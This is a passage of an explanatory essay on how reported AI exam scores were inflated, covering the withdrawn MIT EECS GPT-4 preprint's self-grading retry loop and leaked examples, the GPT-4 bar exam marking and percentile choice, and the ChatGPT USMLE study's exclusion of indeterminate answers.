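*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a more general form of this result for independent attempts. With a = 98% and f = 20%, an accepted answer is wrong 2% of the time on a question that the model usually solves (p = 0.9) and 65% of the time on one that it rarely solves (p = 0.1). Most questions that reached the later steps of Zhang and colleagues' procedure were hard for GPT-4, so the answers accepted at those steps are the weakest evidence in the score.

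Retrying is safe if the checker never accepts a wrong answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) gives the example of a formal proof checker. It may reject a valid proof or run out of time, but another attempt can make up for that. Unit tests and language models can accept wrong answers, so more attempts produce more accepted answers without showing which are right.

The attempts on the MIT test were certainly not independent, since GPT-4 may repeat the same mistake and the grader may object to it every time. Judging roughly from the table of reported rates, about a third of the retried questions passed at each of the three middle steps (9 of 29, 6 of 20 and 5 of 14), and then all nine remaining questions passed at the last step. The expert prompts may not explain that last result, because adding two experts in the published loop also adds up to ten more graded answers.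 If each of these answers independently had a one-in-three chance of acceptance, a question would have a 98% chance of passing, and there would be an 85% chance that all nine passed.

Multiple-choice questions, which made up 16% of the test set, are even easier to pass by retrying until the grader accepts. With four options, random guessing finds the right answer within 15 tries almost 99% of the time.

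### Unsolvable questions and leaked solutions

Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, three MIT EECS students, found the paper on June 16, the day after it appeared. They doubted the method within an hour, and within two hours they had concluded that the dataset was also suspect. Zhang and colleagues had said they reviewed the dataset by hand.

The students found at least ten test questions that nobody could solve with the information given. According to 新智元, one asks for a comparison of the weights of two disks and is introduced as a variation on problem 2, which is missing. Another asks what is wrong with the output of a command that GPT-4 could not run, and the question also depends on an IP address known only at MIT. At least one item is a statement with no question in it. Splitting the 1,680 questions into 4,550 parts may have caused some of these problems, because a part often relies on earlier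 text.

The unsolvable and invalid items made up about 4% of the test set, or 11 to 12 questions. With correct grading, the score should therefore have been at most about 96%, barring lucky guesses. GPT-4 already had 97% after the self-critique step, so at least one of these items must have passed by then, and the rest passed at the expert step. For each item, either the grader accepted an unfounded answer or GPT-4 had obtained the solution from somewhere else.

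The few-shot prompts sometimes contained the answer to the test question. The program searched the dataset for the questions whose embeddings were most similar to that of the test question, and added three of them to the prompt with their solutions. If the dataset contains a second copy of a question, this search will put it at the top. The test set alone contained 14 questions that duplicated others exactly or differed by a few characters. Some of the worked examples were word for word the same as the question GPT-4 had to answer.

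To see how common this was, the students measured the longest run of characters that a question shared with one of its examples and divided it by the length of the shorter text. This ratio was high for many questions. Two parts of one problem can share a long introduction and then ask for different things, so a high ratio isn't always a sign of a leak. But even then, the solution to one part may reveal most of the solution to the other. The students accepted the use of worked examples as long as the examples differed enough from the test question.

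They also found programming errors. The function for zero-shot prompts expects a role for the model and then a question, but the loop supplies the question first and the expert second. GPT-4 was therefore told that it *was* the exam question, then asked to answer the name of an expert. It may often have answered the exam question anyway, since the text was still in the prompt. But the paper describes a different procedure, and if the same code produced the 0.90, even the first row of the table isn't an ordinary zero-shot rate.

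### The partial regrade

Chowdhuri and colleagues then ran the zero-shot test themselves and had people mark the answers. By their last update, they had covered 96 questions, a third of the test set. About 58% of the answers were correct and about 32% were incorrect. Each remaining answer was either mostly correct or a response to an invalid question.

The students stressed that this result was preliminary. They had marked some of the answers themselves and passed some to volunteers with doctoral-level expertise, and they had not yet double-checked the grades. They put the spreadsheet online and invited corrections. Even if the 96 questions were a random third of the test set, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. The rate also depends on how the last 10% is treated. It would be 64% if all of those questions were invalid and excluded from the denominator, and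 68% if all of the answers were mostly correct and earned credit, although Zhang and colleagues' own rule required full marks.

*The Rise of Lame LLM Papers*, an article from the Indian technology outlet AIM, gives GPT-4's score in the students' zero-shot run as 62.5%, compared with the 90% in the paper, but doesn't explain where the number comes from. It equals exactly 60 out of 96, so it could be a count from the same spreadsheet at another time, or the 58% plus about four mostly correct answers. This is only a guess, because 62.5% also fits many other sample sizes. The 58% is the better figure to cite because the students published it themselves, with the number of questions and a warning that it might change.

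Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that the grader was lenient. Across the whole dataset, GPT-4 got 91% on open-ended questions but only 81% on multiple choice, where guessing helps the model and the grader has almost no room for judgment. It got 89% on the 147 parts whose official solution is an image, and 79% on questions that include an image. The published loop sends GPT-4 only text. If the same was true for the full dataset, GPT-4 was marked correct on about four out of five questions that include an image without seeing the image. Some of these results may have other explanations, since many images only illustrate what the text already explains, and MIT's multiple-choice questions may be unusually tricky. A human check of a few dozen answers would have shown whether the grader was lenient.

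### Grader, retries and leaks

The grader probably accounts for most of the inflation. The first step involved no retries and no worked examples, yet GPT-4 marked 90% of its own answers correct, while the students found 58% to 68% correct. Even if the grader accepted every right answer, it would also have had to accept roughly 70% to 75% of the wrong ones to reach 90%. The estimate is rough because the students marked new answers from their own run, and their markers may have been stricter than an MIT instructor. The grader's errors also can't have been spread evenly across questions. If it had passed three quarters of wrong answers at random, most of the 29 rejected questions would have passed at the second step, but only about a third did. It probably accepted almost any answer to some questions and rejected most answers to others.

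Retrying can explain at most the remaining 10 points, since the program only retried the 29 questions that GPT-4 had marked wrong. Some of those points may be deserved, because a model can get a question right after failing it once. But even if all 29 questions ended with a right answer, the true rate, counting the best of many attempts, would be about 68% to 78%.

The leaked solutions affected the same 10 points. They could first help at the few-shot step, which added about nine questions. The worked examples stayed in the prompt for the chain-of-thought step, which added about six more. It is impossible to tell from the rates how many of these 15 questions were solved because of a leak and how many because of another attempt. Separating the two would require running every question once, with worked examples from a source free of leaks, and having people grade the results. The students also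 released answers from prompts with expert roles, but had not had time to check them.

Fixing the retry loop would therefore not have made the score accurate. If the group had stopped after one attempt and reported 90%, that figure would still have been far too high.

### The withdrawal

On June 24, three of the paper's senior co-authors, Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim of MIT, published a statement. In the passages that Wccftech (2023) quotes, they write that many co-authors had not agreed to the posting, and that Drori posted the paper although people had told him about problems that needed fixing first. iSchools reports that Solar-Lezama also told the *Chronicle* that MIT instructors had not permitted the use of their course materials, although Drori had assured him that they had. Several authors were undergraduates, and Chowdhuri and colleagues asked readers to hold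 the supervising authors responsible instead.

Drori withdrew the preprint on the same day. The only reason given in the notice is that the group did not receive permission to release the data or the model it had trained on them. The notice doesn't mention the grader, the leaked solutions or the score, so someone who finds the paper today may well conclude that the result was sound and that the lack of permission was the only problem.

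The co-authors' statement ends with "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree," which goes further than the evidence. Answering 58% of questions correctly at the first attempt might be enough to pass some courses and not others, and nobody had tested GPT-4 on the laboratory work and projects that a degree also involves. The students were more careful, saying, as 新智元 reports, that language models may be able to pass MIT's exams but that this paper had not shown it. Models have since improved, and a committee at MIT (2026) concluded in August 2026 that AI can already do many of the problems and assignments in the university's classes.

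### A loop in plain sight

Zhang and colleagues disclosed how they got to 100%. They write that they applied each further method to the questions that had not yet scored 5 out of 5, and anyone could read the loop in their code. Davis had to infer from indirect signs whether the Codex system consulted the answer key, whereas the students could point to the line that calls the grader and the line that stops the loop when the grader accepts an answer. Without the code and the data, the students would probably not have found the swapped inputs or the duplicated questions, and certainly not in two hours.

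The abstract, however, attributes the perfect score to "prompt engineering", a term few readers would take to include repeated checks against the official solution. The paper's paragraph on limitations covers the time GPT-4 takes to answer and grade a question (about a minute) and its limit on prompt length, but not how often the grader is wrong.

Even with a fuller account, 100% would not have been a valid success rate, because it means only that GPT-4 gave full marks to at least one of up to 15 answers for every question. This resembles pass@k, except that it counts answers a language model approved rather than correct answers, and there were hints between attempts. To learn how many questions GPT-4 answers correctly on the first try, the students had to generate new answers and find people to mark them, and two thirds of the test set was still unmarked when they posted their last figures.

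## GPT-4 on the bar exam: essays marked by the authors

Three months before the MIT preprint, OpenAI launched GPT-4 and claimed that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Two of the study's authors marked the written answers, whereas in the MIT test GPT-4 had marked its own. The top 10% figure came from a comparison with an unusually weak group of candidates.

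Katz, Bommarito and colleagues posted *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* as a draft in March 2023. Katz and Bommarito are law professors, and their two co-authors worked at Casetext, a legal AI company. They had early access to GPT-4 and reported that it scored a total of 297 out of 400 points, enough to pass in every state that uses this exam.

### The exam and its scale

The Uniform Bar Exam is a two-day, three-part licensing exam for lawyers. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes it, and most US states use it.

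| Part | Task | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Exam | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 |
| Multistate Essay Exam | 6 essays on legal problems | 3 hours | 120 |
| Multistate Performance Test | 2 practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from supplied documents | 3 hours | 80 |

The pass mark in 2023 ranged from 260 to 273 depending on the state. A candidate generally doesn't need a minimum score on each part, so strong multiple-choice results can make up for weak essays. The NCBE planned to introduce a redesigned exam in July 2026, and its magazine, The Bar Examiner, now calls the older version the legacy exam.

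Essays, like mathematical proofs, need a marker's judgment, and a mark of 4 out of 6 may be harder to earn in one year or state than in another. The NCBE therefore converts the written marks to the scale of the multiple-choice part. Albanese (2014), in *Scaling It's Not Just for Fish or Mountains*, gives the formula:

scaled essay score = multiple-choice mean + (essay score − essay mean) / essay SD × multiple-choice SD.

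The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their mean. In Albanese's example, candidates in one jurisdiction average 70 on the essays with an SD of 9, and 139.2 on multiple choice with an SD of 15. Someone who scores 79 on the essays is one SD above the essay mean, so they get a scaled score one SD above the multiple-choice mean, which is 154.2.

This procedure cancels out general leniency. If the graders gave every candidate five extra marks, the essay mean would rise by five and nobody's scaled score would change. Scaling doesn't correct uneven grading, and Albanese warns that it cannot make up for graders who are poorly trained or misapply the guidelines.

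### Who marked GPT-4's essays

GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, averaged over all runs, compared with 68% for students on the NCBE's practice platform. Katz and colleagues converted GPT-4's result to 157 points. A program graded the answers by comparing GPT-4's first choice with the official key. OpenAI also checked whether the test questions were in GPT-4's training data and found that they were not.

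The written questions came from the July 2022 exam. Katz and colleagues tried several prompts and formats, and noticed that GPT-4 wrote more detailed answers when it received one subquestion at a time. They therefore split each essay question into its subquestions, lightly reworded as complete sentences, and split the performance tasks in the same way. Human candidates see all the subquestions together and must divide their time among them. Unlike some of the Codex rewrites, the change gives away no law, but it may have helped GPT-4 cover every point.

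Two of the authors, a tenured law professor and an attorney licensed in several jurisdictions, marked each answer out of 6. They compared the answers with "representative good answers", which are real candidates' essays that state bars publish after each exam. GPT-4's six essays averaged 4.2, with the highest mark in evidence law (5.0) and the lowest in civil procedure (3.5). The performance tasks also averaged 4.2 after rounding. Most states treat a 4 as a passing mark.

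The two markers evidently knew they were reading GPT-4's work. Katz and colleagues write that the two reviewed "the model output", describe no blinding at this stage, and mention no human essays mixed in. According to the draft, peers also received "blinded samples" of the answers and independently reached assessments that matched or exceeded the authors' own. In the final version, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024), the peers received "selected samples", and the word "independently" is gone. Katz and colleagues don't explain the change. The later wording is weaker evidence, because the authors may have chosen the samples and the peers may have known that GPT-4 wrote them.

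### From marks to points

Katz and colleagues say their total was graded as a human test taker's would be, but their essay and performance points match a simple proportion of the maximum. A mark of 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, which gives 84 of the 120 essay points and 56 of the 80 performance points. Adding 157 for multiple choice makes 297. OpenAI's figure of 298 differs only in the multiple-choice part.

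The official formula requires the marks that the same graders gave other candidates, and Katz and colleagues had none. Suppose the multiple-choice mean was 140 with an SD of 15. If human candidates would also have averaged 4.2 with these two markers, GPT-4's written score would be 140, the same as under the simple proportion. If they would have averaged 3.5 with an SD of 0.7, the written score would be 155 and the total 312. If they would have averaged 4.9 with the same SD, the written score would be 125 and the total 282. The simple proportion could therefore have helped or hurt GPT-4. Because there were no human essays for comparison, any leniency by the two markers also raised GPT-4's score.

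### Departures from the official marking

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, lists three ways the marking differed from the NCBE's procedure. Official graders work from detailed guidelines and a sheet of the points each essay should cover, while Katz and colleagues report no rubric. The good answers are a poor substitute for one because nobody outside the state bars knows what marks they received. Maryland's examiners say they are not average passing answers, but not necessarily perfect either, so an essay about as good as one of them could deserve a range of marks.

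The official graders are also trained to mark this exam, and the two authors do not report having had such training. Before the real marking begins, all graders in a jurisdiction blindly mark the same 30 essays of varying quality, first ranking them and then scoring them, until they apply the scale consistently. The authors instead discussed each mark with each other. This may have removed careless errors, but it couldn't show whether their standard for a 4 matched a bar examiner's.

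None of this proves that the marks were too high, since Martínez did not have trained graders mark the essays again. The main evidence for lenient marking is indirect: GPT-4 did much worse on other writing exams, reaching only the 8th to 22nd percentile on Advanced Placement English Literature and about the 54th on the writing section of the GRE, an admission test for graduate school. But those exams test different skills, and a model could answer legal questions well and still be mediocre at literary analysis.

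Some evidence also suggests that the authors marked carefully. They gave ChatGPT's essays an average of only 3.0, and they took marks off GPT-4 for specific mistakes, such as miscalculating who inherits when a trust is invalid and misapplying the Rule Against Perpetuities, a notoriously difficult rule of property law. In the final version, they add that they tried to be somewhat conservative and could not directly replicate the NCBE's process.

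GPT-4's pass doesn't depend on exact marks. It scored 297 points, and the most common pass mark is 270. By the authors' own conversion, it would still have passed if its written answers had averaged 3.4 out of 6 instead of 4.2. Comparisons with human candidates are much more sensitive to the marks. Martínez calculates that a written score nine points lower would have moved GPT-4's essays from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July candidates. Nine points correspond to only 0.27 of a mark, and two untrained markers could easily be off by that much.

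### Where the 90th percentile came from

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower, so it can change even if the answers stay the same. In a footnote to their draft, Katz and colleagues write that, on a chart from a recent exam, GPT-4's total was "approaching the 90th percentile". Others repeated this more loosely. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, a press release from Katz's university, Illinois Tech, reports that GPT-4 scored 75 percent on the bar exam and that this put it in the 90th percentile. This mixes up its multiple-choice accuracy with its rank on the whole exam. *OpenAI and Bucerius Center Collaborate on GPT-4 Evaluation Paper*, from Bucerius Law School in Hamburg, where Katz and Bommarito also had positions, puts the same result in the top 15%.

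The NCBE did not publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam, and Martínez found no source for the figure in OpenAI's technical report. But Illinois published percentile charts for its own, similar exam until 2019. A total score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart but at the 70th on the July 2018 chart.

The difference comes from who takes the exam in each month. Most law students take it in July, soon after graduating, and many of those who fail try again in February. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam. Repeaters pass much less often. In February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates. On the charts Martínez used, the median total was about 264 in February and 282 in July. By choosing the February chart, Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4 mostly with people who had already failed the exam.

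Martínez took OpenAI's scores as given (298 in total, with 158 on multiple choice and 140 on the written parts) and estimated GPT-4's percentile among three other groups of test takers.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
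| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

OpenAI had reported a rise from the 10th percentile for GPT-3.5 to the 90th for GPT-4. Martínez estimates a rise from the 1st to the 68th among July candidates, so GPT-4's lead over its predecessor remains very large.

### The bell curve behind the estimates

The first two rows of the table come from real charts. No such charts exist for first-time candidates or for those who passed, so Martínez assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, a bell curve determined by its mean and SD. The assumption is reasonable for a standardized test, and the NCBE's published graphs of multiple-choice scores look roughly normal.

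First-time candidates average 143.8 on multiple choice. Scaling gives the written parts about the same mean, so Martínez doubled the figure to get a mean total of 287.6. The SD of the total was not public, but New York's pass mark and pass rate make it possible to estimate one:

SD = (pass mark − mean) / z,

where z is the point on a standard bell curve below which the share of failing candidates lies. The percentiles that Martínez reports imply an SD of about 35. GPT-4's 298 is then 0.3 SDs above the mean, and about 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point.

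To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed every total below 270, about 31% of the curve. GPT-4 then beats (62 − 31)/(100 − 31), or 45%, of those who remain. The paper's abstract gives about the 48th percentile, but the table and the results section give the 45th, which matches this calculation. The abstract's figure may come from another table in the paper, which lists the 48th percentile for a score of 300.

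The 15th percentile for essays is less reliable than the other estimates. To get it, Martínez removed all written scores below 135, which assumes that nobody with such a score passes. But a candidate with 130 on the written parts and 150 on multiple choice passes comfortably. Martínez admits that the assumption is implausible but expects the errors on the two halves of the exam to cancel out, which they probably don't. If the correlation between the two halves were 0.7, for example, the same bell curves would put GPT-4's essays near the 20th percentile of those who passed.

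The right row depends on the claim. The July group or first-time candidates are fair choices for a claim about "test takers". The comparison with people who passed suits a claim about lawyers, but it is a harsh standard, because someone who passes with exactly 270 points is at the 0th percentile of that group and gets the same license as everyone else in it. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, as Martínez points out, so a high percentile on this exam means less than one on a competitive admission test.

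### Two separate faults

Using the February chart to support a claim about test takers in general was a clear error. It raised GPT-4's percentile by about 22 points without affecting its score, and anyone with the July chart can correct it. The authors' marking may have affected the score itself, but by an unknown amount. If lenient marking inflated the July percentile by another 20 points, GPT-4's correct total would be about 280, and the authors would have given the written answers about half a mark too much on average. That is possible, but only a second marking could show whether it happened.

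Katz and colleagues made such a check possible by putting all the model's written answers online, with their marks for each subquestion and links to the good answers. They encouraged readers to judge the essays for themselves. Martínez calls their paper "very well-documented and transparent" about how they computed the scores. OpenAI did the most to spread the percentile but did not explain how the percentile was calculated, although it described its percentiles in general as conservative.

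### Temperature and prompts

Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice test and got 75.6%, compared with the original 75.7%. The replication used the two original prompts, one of which asked for an explanation of the answer, at five settings of temperature (the randomness in word choice) between 0 and 1, with five runs of each combination. Neither the temperature nor the choice between these two prompts made a significant difference, and the averages for the ten combinations ranged from 75.0% to 76.6%.

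Larger changes to the prompt did matter. With only the instruction "Please answer the following question" before each question, GPT-4 got 70.9% right. With a carefully formatted prompt that mentioned the bar exam and included sample questions with explained answers, it got 79.5%. The two prompts differ in several ways, so it isn't clear how much the sample questions contributed.

Martínez converts these rates to scaled scores of about 150 and 164. If the written score stays at 140, the totals are 290 and 304, or roughly the 59th and 75th percentile of July candidates. The prompt alone can move GPT-4's rank by about 16 percentile points, almost as much as switching from the February to the July chart. Katz and colleagues used prompts that gave a result in between, and they reported the average over their runs instead of the best one.

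### The authors' reply

Martínez posted a first version of the critique in May 2023. Two weeks later, Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile, as *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reports. They called it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used a chart from before the pandemic, when students were probably better prepared.

Neither reason addresses the objection about February candidates. If learning suffered in the pandemic, GPT-4 would rank higher among more recent candidates. But the July chart, which puts GPT-4 at the 68th percentile, also predates the pandemic. Discarding some high marks would make the score more cautious but would not change the comparison group. Reuters adds that the two planned to correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper. That version cites Martínez and describes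 the marking more cautiously, but the marks and the total of 297 are unchanged. Its main text gives no percentile for the total score.

### Marking without knowing the author

Researchers can mark a model's essays themselves and still get a credible result. Two months before GPT-4's launch, Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, reported how ChatGPT did on four real exams at the University of Minnesota, with 95 multiple-choice and 12 essay questions. Choi generated the answers and had them mixed in with the students' exams. His three co-authors graded them all as part of their normal marking, without knowing which exams were ChatGPT's, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Four Professors Reflect on their Globally Reported ChatGPT Experiment*. ChatGPT passed all four courses with an average of C+.

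Blind grading made it harder for the professors to consciously favor or penalize ChatGPT, but at least two of the three correctly guessed which exams were ChatGPT's, partly because the grammar was flawless and the text repetitive, Business Insider reports. Because they graded on a curve, a generally lenient professor would have raised the students' marks along with ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's C+ can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 4.2, since ChatGPT then ran on an older model and the exams were different. Martínez cites a 2023 study by Blair-Stanek and colleagues in which GPT-4 itself performed below average on law school exams.

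The 2026 Thai bar study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues goes further, because its blinded examiners were also trained to mark that exam. The models' failing average therefore can't be explained by graders who were new to the exam or wanted a model to pass. Even those examiners sometimes disagreed, so a study needs several graders per essay and should report how much their marks differed.

Language models may make a second marking cheaper. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* describes how Eric Posner, a law professor there, ran a large contracts exam through ChatGPT months after grading it and found a very high correlation between his grades and ChatGPT's. A high correlation means that the two graders rank the essays similarly, but one may still be more generous. If one grader gave every essay one mark out of 6 more than the other did, their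 grades would still correlate perfectly. The extra mark would do no harm in a class graded on a curve, but it would add 33 points to a model's total under the conversion that Katz and colleagues used.

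## ChatGPT on the medical licensing exam: unclear answers left out

In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on the US Medical Licensing Exam (USMLE). Graders could call an answer indeterminate, whereas the two lawyers who later marked GPT-4's bar exam gave every answer a mark. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues calculated each success rate with and without the indeterminate answers. On one part of the exam, the rate was 75.0% without them and 45.4% with them. The pass mark is about 60%.

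The paper appeared in February 2023 and concluded that ChatGPT performed "at or near the passing threshold". Most of its authors worked at AnsibleHealth, an online clinic for chronic lung disease. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor.

### Sample questions in three formats

The USMLE consists of three exams. Students usually take Step 1, on basic science, after two years of medical school and Step 2 CK (clinical knowledge) in their fourth year. Doctors take Step 3 after at least half a year of further training. The real questions are secret, so Kung and colleagues used 376 official sample questions released in June 2022, after ChatGPT's training data ended. They report removing all questions with images or graphs, which left 350.

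ChatGPT received each question in three formats, always in a new chat. The first was open-ended, with no answer choices. The second was the original multiple-choice question, word for word. The third added a request to explain why each choice was right or wrong. The people entering the questions varied the added wording so that no single phrasing could bias the results.

Physicians then gave each answer one of three verdicts, defined in the preprint that Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2022) posted in December under the same title.

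| Verdict | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Matches the official key | Names the correct concept, is specific and clinically sound |
| Inaccurate | Selects a wrong choice | Concerns an unrelated concept or is not clinically sound |
| Indeterminate | Selects nothing, gives an answer that is not on the list, or says there is too little information | Anything else, including generic advice |

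### Two rates for every test

| Exam and format | Right | Wrong | Indeterminate | Rate without indeterminate answers | Rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, open-ended | 54 | 18 | 47 | 75.0% | 45.4% |
| Step 1, multiple choice | 43 | 34 | 42 | 55.8% | 36.1% |
| Step 1, with explanation | 49 | 27 | 43 | 64.5% | 41.2% |
| Step 2 CK, open-ended | 59 | 37 | 13 | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Step 2 CK, multiple choice | 62 | 43 | 4 | 59.1% | 56.9% |
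| Step 2 CK, with explanation | 54 | 49 | 6 | 52.4% | 49.5% |
| Step 3, open-ended | 75 | 34 | 13 | 68.8% | 61.5% |
| Step 3, multiple choice | 68 | 43 | 11 | 61.3% | 55.7% |
| Step 3, with explanation | 73 | 39 | 10 | 65.2% | 59.8% |

The rates come from the paper, and the counts follow from them if the three exams had 119, 109 and 122 questions. Kung and colleagues give 102 questions for Step 2 CK instead of 109, but 102 doesn't match their percentages or their total of 350.

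In the first row, the physicians accepted 54 of 119 answers, rejected 18 and called 47 indeterminate. Leaving out the 47 indeterminate answers gives 54/72, or 75.0%, a comfortable pass. Including them gives 54/119, or 45.4%, a clear fail. ChatGPT would have needed 18 more accepted answers, 72 in total, to reach 60% of 119.

Leaving out the indeterminate answers has the same effect as assuming that ChatGPT would have got three quarters of them right if it had answered clearly. That is optimistic, because a model is probably less likely to answer clearly on questions it would get wrong. The 75.0% is the accuracy of the answers that were clear enough to judge, and it should be reported alongside the fact that only 61% of the answers were that clear.

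Six of ChatGPT's nine success rates are above 60% when indeterminate answers are left out, but only one is when they are included. In the plain multiple-choice format that candidates get, ChatGPT scores above 60% only on Step 3, and only when the indeterminate answers are left out.

### Image questions that seem to have stayed in

Some of the Step 1 exclusions may have been justified. Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of sample set in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*. They work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps produce the exam. They counted 120 Step 1 questions, of which 27 had an image or another non-text element, leaving 93 with only text.

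The preprint by Kung and colleagues also gives 93 as the number of Step 1 questions after filtering. But its Step 1 percentages, like the published ones, fit a total of 119 questions, so nearly all the image questions seem to have stayed in the Step 1 results. That would help explain why 35% to 39% of the Step 1 answers were indeterminate, compared with 4% to 12% on the other two exams. If a question refers to a picture that ChatGPT never received, the correct response is to say that there is too little information.

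Removing every image question, whatever the model answered, would have been a fair rule. The rate would then be at most 54/93, or 58%, if all 54 right answers in the first row were to text-only questions. For plain multiple choice it would be at most 46%. The image questions may account for much of the gap between 45.4% and 75.0%, but removing them would not raise the result to a pass.

### Wrong or merely unclear

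The USMLE scores a missing answer as incorrect, as Yaneva and colleagues point out, so a human candidate would get no credit for an indeterminate answer. One could argue that an undecided candidate would guess, and that ChatGPT's score should allow for guessing too. Each question has five choices, so random guesses on the 42 Step 1 questions with indeterminate answers would add about eight correct answers and raise the rate from 36% to 43%.

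The open-ended category is broader and more troublesome. Suppose the right diagnosis is one form of anemia and ChatGPT names another. A physician could reasonably file this answer under "any other response", because it is neither accurate nor about an unrelated concept. In the multiple-choice version, the same mistake would count as a wrong answer. This may be one reason Step 1 has 34 wrong answers in multiple choice and only 18 in the open-ended format.

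Small changes in these verdicts have a large effect on the higher rate, which leaves out indeterminate answers. The open-ended Step 1 results work out to 51 right, 24 wrong and 44 indeterminate in the preprint, and 54, 18 and 47 in the published paper. The rate with all answers rose by 2.5 percentage points, and the rate without the indeterminate ones rose by 7. Relabeling a wrong answer as indeterminate raises only the second rate, without adding a right answer.

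### Two physicians and a third

Two physicians judged every answer without seeing each other's verdicts, after practicing on 20 of the questions. A third physician decided the 21 questions on which they could not agree. According to the preprint, four of the authors did the judging.

Kung and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

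κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was above 0.9 for multiple choice, where the physicians mostly had to compare a choice with the key, and between 0.74 and 0.81 for open-ended answers. If both physicians used the three verdicts in the proportions of the first row of the table, they would agree on 38% of answers by chance. A kappa of 0.74 to 0.81 would then mean that they agreed on 84% to 88% of answers and disagreed on 14 to 19 out of 119. Only 21 questions in the whole study went to a third physician, so the first two probably settled some disputes between themselves.

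These are good values for judgments of free text, but the graders could still have been lenient in the same way, as could the two bar exam markers. Kung and colleagues acknowledge that human grading is prone to error and bias.

### Taking away the answer choices

Removing the choices should make a question harder, because a candidate can no longer guess, rule out implausible choices or recognize the right answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave recent models the same questions with and without choices. On MedQA-USMLE, a set of licensing-style questions that current models have nearly mastered, the average score of twelve models fell from 88.0% with choices to 59.3% without them. GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored highest without choices, fell from 94.7% to 76.5%.

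Guessing explains only part of the drop. If the models had known 59.3% of the answers and guessed blindly among four choices on the rest, they would have scored 69.5% in multiple choice, 18.5 points below their actual score. Nananukul and Kejriwal attribute much of the drop to models' ability to use the choices, and conclude that multiple-choice scores don't measure what a model could produce unaided.

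Changing the format can also make a question ambiguous. Many exam questions ask for the best next step or the true statement among those listed. Without the list, several answers may be defensible, but the key contains only one. One question in the study, from an Indian entrance exam, asks for the true statement about a certain milk tooth. Many statements about that tooth are true, so a model that gives one not in the key will probably be marked wrong.

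Grading open-ended answers also takes judgment. Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Sonnet 5 as the grader, with the same instructions for every model. An outside expert reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49. The expert was a veterinarian, and the sample is too small to rule out an error rate of several percent, but errors on that scale could not produce a drop of almost 29 points.

In 2023, by contrast, ChatGPT mostly did better without answer choices. With all answers counted, it scored 9 points higher on Step 1 and 6 points higher on Step 3, but slightly lower on Step 2 CK. A plausible explanation is that the open-ended definition of "accurate" was easier to satisfy than an exact match with the answer key. The rewritten questions may also have steered ChatGPT towards a definite answer. Hiding the choices is unlikely to have made the questions themselves easier.

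### The authors' case and the headlines

Kung and colleagues printed the lower rates beside the higher ones for every exam and format, and published their criteria and ChatGPT's raw answers. They also toned down their conclusion about ChatGPT's performance, from "comfortably within the passing range" in the preprint to "approaches the passing range" in the published paper. Yaneva and colleagues criticize the preprint's wording but cite the published version, which doesn't contain it.

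A licensing exam gives no credit for an indeterminate answer, but it is reasonable to treat such answers separately when judging how useful the chatbot is. For a student or doctor, a response saying that there isn't enough information is less dangerous than one that confidently names the wrong drug. A user could also ask again for a definite answer, which this test did not allow.

According to the abstract, which includes neither set of percentages, ChatGPT was at or near the passing threshold on all three exams. On Step 1, it got 36% to 45% of all questions right, so the claim is true for that exam only if the indeterminate answers are left out.

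The headlines went further. Yaneva and colleagues quote two from January 2023, one in MedPage Today saying that AI "passes U.S. Medical Licensing Exam" and one in Medscape saying that ChatGPT had passed without cramming. IFLScience repeated the preprint's claim of a comfortable pass. The American Medical Association's *ChatGPT passed the USMLE. What does it mean for med ed?* reported a pass "at 60% accuracy", which is the approximate pass mark and not one of the 18 rates in the paper. The favorable conclusion spread without the numbers behind it, and readers could not learn from the coverage that a second set of rates existed.

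### The same questions under a strict rule

Yaneva and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test in February and March 2023 and scored every answer as either correct or wrong. An answer was correct only if ChatGPT identified the official answer as the single correct choice. It was wrong if ChatGPT named two choices, none, or one that was not on the list. They asked every question three times and reported each run separately.

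ChatGPT did better under this rule than in the original study. On text-only questions, it scored 67% to 70% on Step 1, 68% to 72% on Step 2 CK and 60% to 65% on Step 3. Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023), in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, had also found 64.4% on 87 Step 1 questions. The claim that ChatGPT could reach the passing range was therefore roughly right, although the results of Kung and colleagues were weak evidence for it. It is unclear why ChatGPT left so many Step 1 questions undecided in their test. The image questions can't fully explain it, and OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime.

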